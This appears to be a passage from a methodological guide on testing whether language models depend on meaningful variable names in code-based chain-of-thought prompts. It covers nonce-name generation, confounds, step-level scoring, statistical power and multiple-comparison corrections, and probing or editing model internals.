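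The placeholder condition also solves a problem from the previous section, where two drops in accuracy couldn't determine three effects. If `var3` is familiar and hints at nothing, its drop of 11 points is the effect of losing the right name. Nonce names lower accuracy by 15 points, so unfamiliarity accounts for the other 4. Swapped names lower it by 28, so the false hint accounts for the other 17. The misdirection of 13 points is the 17 from the false hint minus the 4 from unfamiliarity. It therefore understates the harm of a false hint whenever unfamiliarity also lowers accuracy, and it could be negative even for a model that the swapped names misled.

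A binding effect of zero would mean that the model didn't need the names to stay the same from one exemplar to the next. The model could still have chosen its own names for the new sentence and tracked them perfectly.

The share puts the label effect in proportion. With scores of 90, 75 and 60 for meaningful names, nonce names and no steps, the steps bring a benefit of 30 points, of which 15 disappear with the names:

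(90 − 75) / (90 − 60) = 15/30 = 1/2

The other half of the benefit remains after the renaming, but it may not come from reasoning, since it includes the effect of anything else the steps provide, such as a fixed order of work.

The share is useless when the steps bring no benefit. If the model also scored 90% without steps, the formula would divide by zero. If it scored 88% without steps, the share would be 750%, and if it scored 92%, the share would be −750%. The share is also unreliable when the benefit is small. Suppose names account for exactly 2 points and the steps add 4 points, give or take 3. The benefit could then be anywhere from 1 to 7 points, and the share anywhere from 200% to 29%. The experimenter should report such results in points and leave the share out.

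### Making and screening nonsense words

The nonsense words `wug` and `dax` are poor variable names for a new experiment. Linguists and psychologists have used them for decades, so a model has probably seen them in texts about grammar, where they usually stand for nouns.

A program can generate better invented words. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) needed such words for puzzles about revising beliefs. They trained a simple model on lists of words to predict each letter from the ones before it, with separate probabilities for the beginning, middle and end of a word. The model produced strings that look like English, and they then removed real English words, repeated letters and unpronounceable groups of consonants.

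They argue that such words have no meaning for any model, so correct answers can come only from reasoning. But one of the words they print, "Atool", stands for a kind of tool. Their filter removed whole English words but evidently missed words that contain one. They also gave some words noun or adjective endings, which suited their sentences but would be a mistake here, because an ending like "-ed" suggests a verb.

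For variable names, the screening could go as follows:

1. Generate several hundred lower-case candidates and remove real words, Python's own terms and common abbreviations such as `aux`. Also remove anything that contains one of these or is one letter away from a grammatical term.
2. Split each candidate into tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, in the place where it will appear in the program. Keep those with as many tokens as the meaningful names. Two-part names such as `brelk_tovane` make this easier, since `main_auxiliary` has two parts as well.
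3. Show the model the names without any exemplars and measure how likely it is to store each part of a sentence in each one. Discard a name if the model clearly prefers one part.
4. Group the survivors into sets of four that begin with different letters and look nothing alike, because a model can mix up similar names whatever they mean.
5. Rotate the names within each set, so that every name holds the auxiliary in some runs and the object, subject or verb in others. A leftover association then helps about as often as it hurts.

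Variable names should be lowercase in every condition, because programmers mostly use capital letters for classes and constants, and `Wug` may split into different tokens from `wug`.

### Other explanations and how to rule them out

Each row gives something besides meaning that could raise or lower a score, and a way to control it.

| Confound | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Token count and letter case | Long or oddly split names may be harder to copy | Match token counts for each model; use lower case throughout |
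| Comments and instructions | "Find the main subject" gives the meaning back | Delete such words in every condition, or run each condition with and without them |
| Assignments in a fixed order | The model can learn that line 1 holds the auxiliary and ignore the names | Shuffle the four assignment lines between exemplars |
| Ceiling effect | A score near 100% leaves no room for names to help | Try the task without steps first; lengthen the sentences if the score is high |
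| One lucky set of names | `wug` may happen to suit the auxiliary | Use about 20 sets |
| Unequal prompt tuning | The format may suit the meaningful names best | Try the same formats in every condition and average over them |
| Unequal exemplars | More or clearer exemplars help by themselves | Use the same eight sentences in every condition |
| Hidden reasoning | The model may translate `wug` into "auxiliary" before answering | Run with reasoning off and on; search any visible reasoning for grammatical terms |

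Prompts being compared can end up with different numbers of exemplars by accident. Mueller and colleagues used four exemplars with code for some models because eight were too long to fit in the prompt. Comparing those scores with the scores without steps mixes the effect of the code with the effect of having fewer exemplars.

The choice of exemplars can also change the size of a naming effect. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with no exemplars, with one exemplar, and with two different pairs of exemplars. Placeholders lowered its accuracy every time, by between 5.9 and 9.2 points. This variation is a reason to test several groups of exemplars before reporting the size of a label effect to the nearest point.

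Prompts also vary with who writes them. To check Chain of Code, Li and colleagues had three people independently write prompts for four tasks. The average across tasks varied by only a few points, but results on single tasks varied more. An experiment on one task, like this one, can't rely on such differences averaging out.

The order in which a model writes things can determine whether an effect appears. Sadhu and colleagues measured how much worse models did when new evidence contradicted their current answer than when it supported it. One version of Google's Gemma 4 showed no gap when it gave its answer before describing the effect of the evidence, but a 26-point gap when it described the effect first. In a Code CoT prompt, an early assignment might similarly affect later ones, so the experimenter should record the order the model used and check whether accuracy depends on it.

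Hidden reasoning is the hardest confound to control in current models. Many of them work through a problem before they write anything the user can see, so the "no steps" condition may include many hidden steps. In the same study, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 67 points with extended reasoning off and 1 point with it on. If a model allows both settings, each one needs its own set of seven scores. A label effect that appears only with reasoning off would mean that the model can make up for bad names when it uses extended reasoning. If the developer hides the reasoning and offers no way to turn it off, the experiment can still measure label reliance in the whole system, but it can't show whether the visible code contributed to the answer.

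### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

The last line of the program specifies how to combine the parts, so a few lines of Python can build the question that follows from the values the model stored in its variables. The experimenter can then compare the correct values, the stored values, and the question the model finally wrote.

| Stored values | Written question | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
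| Correct | Correct | Consistent with using the steps, though the model may have found the answer separately |
| Wrong | Follows from them | The model chose the wrong words for a variable |
| Correct | Wrong | The model failed to retrieve or combine what it had stored |
| Wrong | Correct | The model bypassed its own steps |

Comparing these counts before and after renaming shows whether the old names helped the model choose values or retrieve them. If more questions have correct answers but wrong stored values after renaming, that would suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the variables hold the right values.

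This scoring needs an adjustment when names are inconsistent. The exemplars give `wug` no fixed role, so no value of it is right or wrong. The experimenter can only check whether the program as a whole builds the right question.

An experiment with swapped names should count the errors that follow the misleading word separately from other errors. If the exemplars store the auxiliary in `main_object` but the model stores the object, "the peacocks", there, it has followed the name's ordinary meaning. A model that picked one of the three wrong parts at random would also do this a third of the time. The nonce condition gives a better baseline than random choice because it shows how often the model puts the object in the auxiliary's variable when the names are meaningless. If that happens in 5 of 650 sentences with nonce names and 60 of 650 with swapped names, the swapped names are almost certainly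 responsible for the difference.

The swap should also make different misreadings give different answers. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a function that should return the mean absolute deviation was renamed `mean`, and the variable holding the average was renamed `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5 returned that variable. They attribute this to the variable's new name, but the function's new name would have led to the same error, so the result doesn't show which name misled the model.

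### How many sentences?

Every condition should use the same sentences, because some sentences are harder than others. Comparing results sentence by sentence removes most of that variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test for paired pass/fail results. The test uses only the sentences whose results differ between the two conditions, and checks whether more went from right to wrong than chance would explain.

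Suppose renaming the variables makes 17 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. If the names made no difference, each of these 21 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 4 would have probability 0.007, well below the usual 5% threshold.

The same guide advises working out the sample size before running anything. Let *s* be the share of sentences whose result changes and *d* the net loss. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% level, the number of sentences is roughly:

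*n* = (1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²))² / *d*²

If renaming turns 4% of the sentences from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, then *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.03, and the formula gives about 430 sentences. The exact form of McNemar's test, used for the 21 changes above, needs somewhat more. Comparing 97% with 94% on two separate groups of sentences would take about 750 in each group. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does such calculations, using a simulation when both conditions tend to fail on the same difficult items.

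A test set of 100 sentences, the size used in the original experiment, is large enough to detect a drop as large as code-davinci-002's but far too small to detect a loss of 3 points. With a loss that small, only about five answers would change. Even if all five went from right to wrong, a split that uneven would occur by chance 6.25% of the time, so the result couldn't be significant at the 5% level.

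Seven conditions make 21 possible pairs, and testing them all raises the chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six tests was significant 19% of the time. Among six real models with similar scores on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 differences appeared significant before correcting for the number of tests, and 3 did afterward.

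The experimenter can avoid much of this by choosing a few comparisons in advance. Five would be enough: the label effect, misdirection, the binding effect, the benefit of the steps, and synonyms against placeholders. Holm's method then sorts the five *p*-values, the probabilities that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed. It compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Shen and colleagues combined McNemar's test with this correction when they studied variable types. The experiment needs about 650 sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point loss at the strictest threshold, 0.01.

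### More sentences can't replace more names

If every sentence uses the same four nonce words, adding sentences makes the estimate more precise only for those four words. Suppose the true label effect varies between sets of names with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one set and 650 sentences, the standard error of the estimate is about 5.1 points, nearly all of it from the choice of names. With 20 sets, it falls to about 1.4 points. The number of prompts doesn't have to rise, because each sentence can use just one of the 20 sets.

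Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar problem in evaluations where one model grades another's output. Standard errors that ignored choices such as prompt wording were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. With more data, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often because they kept narrowing around a result that depended on those choices.

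Repeated runs of the same test sentence shouldn't be counted as independent tests. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested models on 36 editing tasks with 13 runs of each. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. This divisor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so the 468 runs were equivalent to between about 38 and 195 independent runs.

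Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the variation due to the choice of questions and finds that it is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On a programming benchmark with 164 problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the problems and averaging the runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

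Running each sentence five times at the model's normal temperature is a safer way to handle this noise than setting the temperature to 0. The latter needs fewer runs, but Wang warns that it can also change the average score. With five runs, the scores are fractions such as 3/5, so McNemar's test no longer applies, and the experimenter should analyse the difference for each sentence instead.

A mixed model can estimate the effect of each condition in one analysis while accounting for differences in how hard the sentences are and how well the sets of names work. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, partly because they also estimate how difficult each item is and where the variation comes from. Mandujano Reyes warns that a mixed model that included only the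 subject of each question, and not the question itself, lost most of the precision gained from pairing.

Finally, the experimenter needs a way to conclude that names *don't* matter. A nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small. The experimenter should decide beforehand what counts as negligible, say 3 points either way, and claim no label effect only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method by Kaplan, which fixed such limits in advance and included two checks that would suit this experiment. One compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The other introduced a change known to have an effect. For variable names, the experimenter could run the meaningful condition twice, then give two parts of the sentence the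 same name, so that one overwrites the other. The experiment is faulty if it finds a difference in the first check or misses the damage in the second.

### Editing the steps and looking inside the model

Equal scores with meaningful and nonsense names don't show whether the model used the variables. The easiest way to find out is to change a variable's value partway through the answer. After the model writes `wug = "haven't"`, the experimenter changes the value to `"hasn't"` and lets the model continue. If the question begins with "Hasn't", the model took the word from the variable. If it begins with "Haven't", the model went back to the original sentence. Zhu and colleagues edited multiplication steps in the same way. The test requires a model that can continue from a partly written answer, which many commercial services don't allow.

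With an open-weight model, researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict something such as whether `wug` holds the subject or the object. If the probe succeeds with nonce names before the model has written the value, the model has probably worked out the variable's role from the exemplars, which the model's accuracy alone can't show.

Probes can easily give overly favourable results. Dawlah and colleagues used a classifier to identify roles. When it read from the end of a sentence, it was almost perfect on pairs of nouns it had trained on, but its accuracy on a new pair was 28%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The probe had apparently learned about particular words rather than a general marker for the role. The naming experiment should therefore train the probe on some sets of names and test it on entirely different ones.

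Even a probe that passes this test doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers could copy the activity at `wug` from a run where `wug` holds the subject into a run where it holds the object, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Making a random change of equal size at the same place would show how much any such disturbance disrupts the answer.

If an edit inside a model doesn't change its answers, the result is hard to interpret unless a separate check shows that the edit was strong enough. As such a check, Dawlah and colleagues tried to swap one noun for another inside three models, but the swap barely changed the models' answers. They acknowledge that their attempt to change who did what may have failed either because they edited the wrong thing or because the edit was too weak.

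### What each pattern of results would allow

In this table, "equal" means the difference is within limits set in advance, and "higher" means the difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. More than one row can apply to the same model.

| Pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Meaningful and synonym equal; both higher than placeholder | The meaning of the names helps the model on this task |
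| Meaningful higher than synonym; synonym and placeholder equal | The exact wording of the prompt matters; there is no evidence that meaning does |
| Meaningful and placeholder equal; both higher than nonce | Unfamiliar words do harm; the loss of meaning doesn't |
| Placeholder higher than swapped; many errors follow the misleading names | The model follows ordinary meanings even when the exemplars contradict them |
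| Placeholder higher than swapped; few errors follow the names | Swapped names disrupt the model, for an unknown reason |
| Meaningful and nonce equal; nonce higher than inconsistent; edited values change the answer | The model learns what the names stand for from the exemplars and uses the variables |
| Meaningful, nonce and inconsistent equal; all higher than no steps | The steps help, but the model doesn't need names with a fixed meaning or role |
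| All conditions equal, including no steps | The steps bring no benefit, so the task can't show whether a model reasons with its variables |
| Nonce lower than no steps | Steps with nonsense names do harm, beyond removing a benefit |
| Label effect with reasoning off, none with it on | The model can make up for uninformative names when it has room to work |
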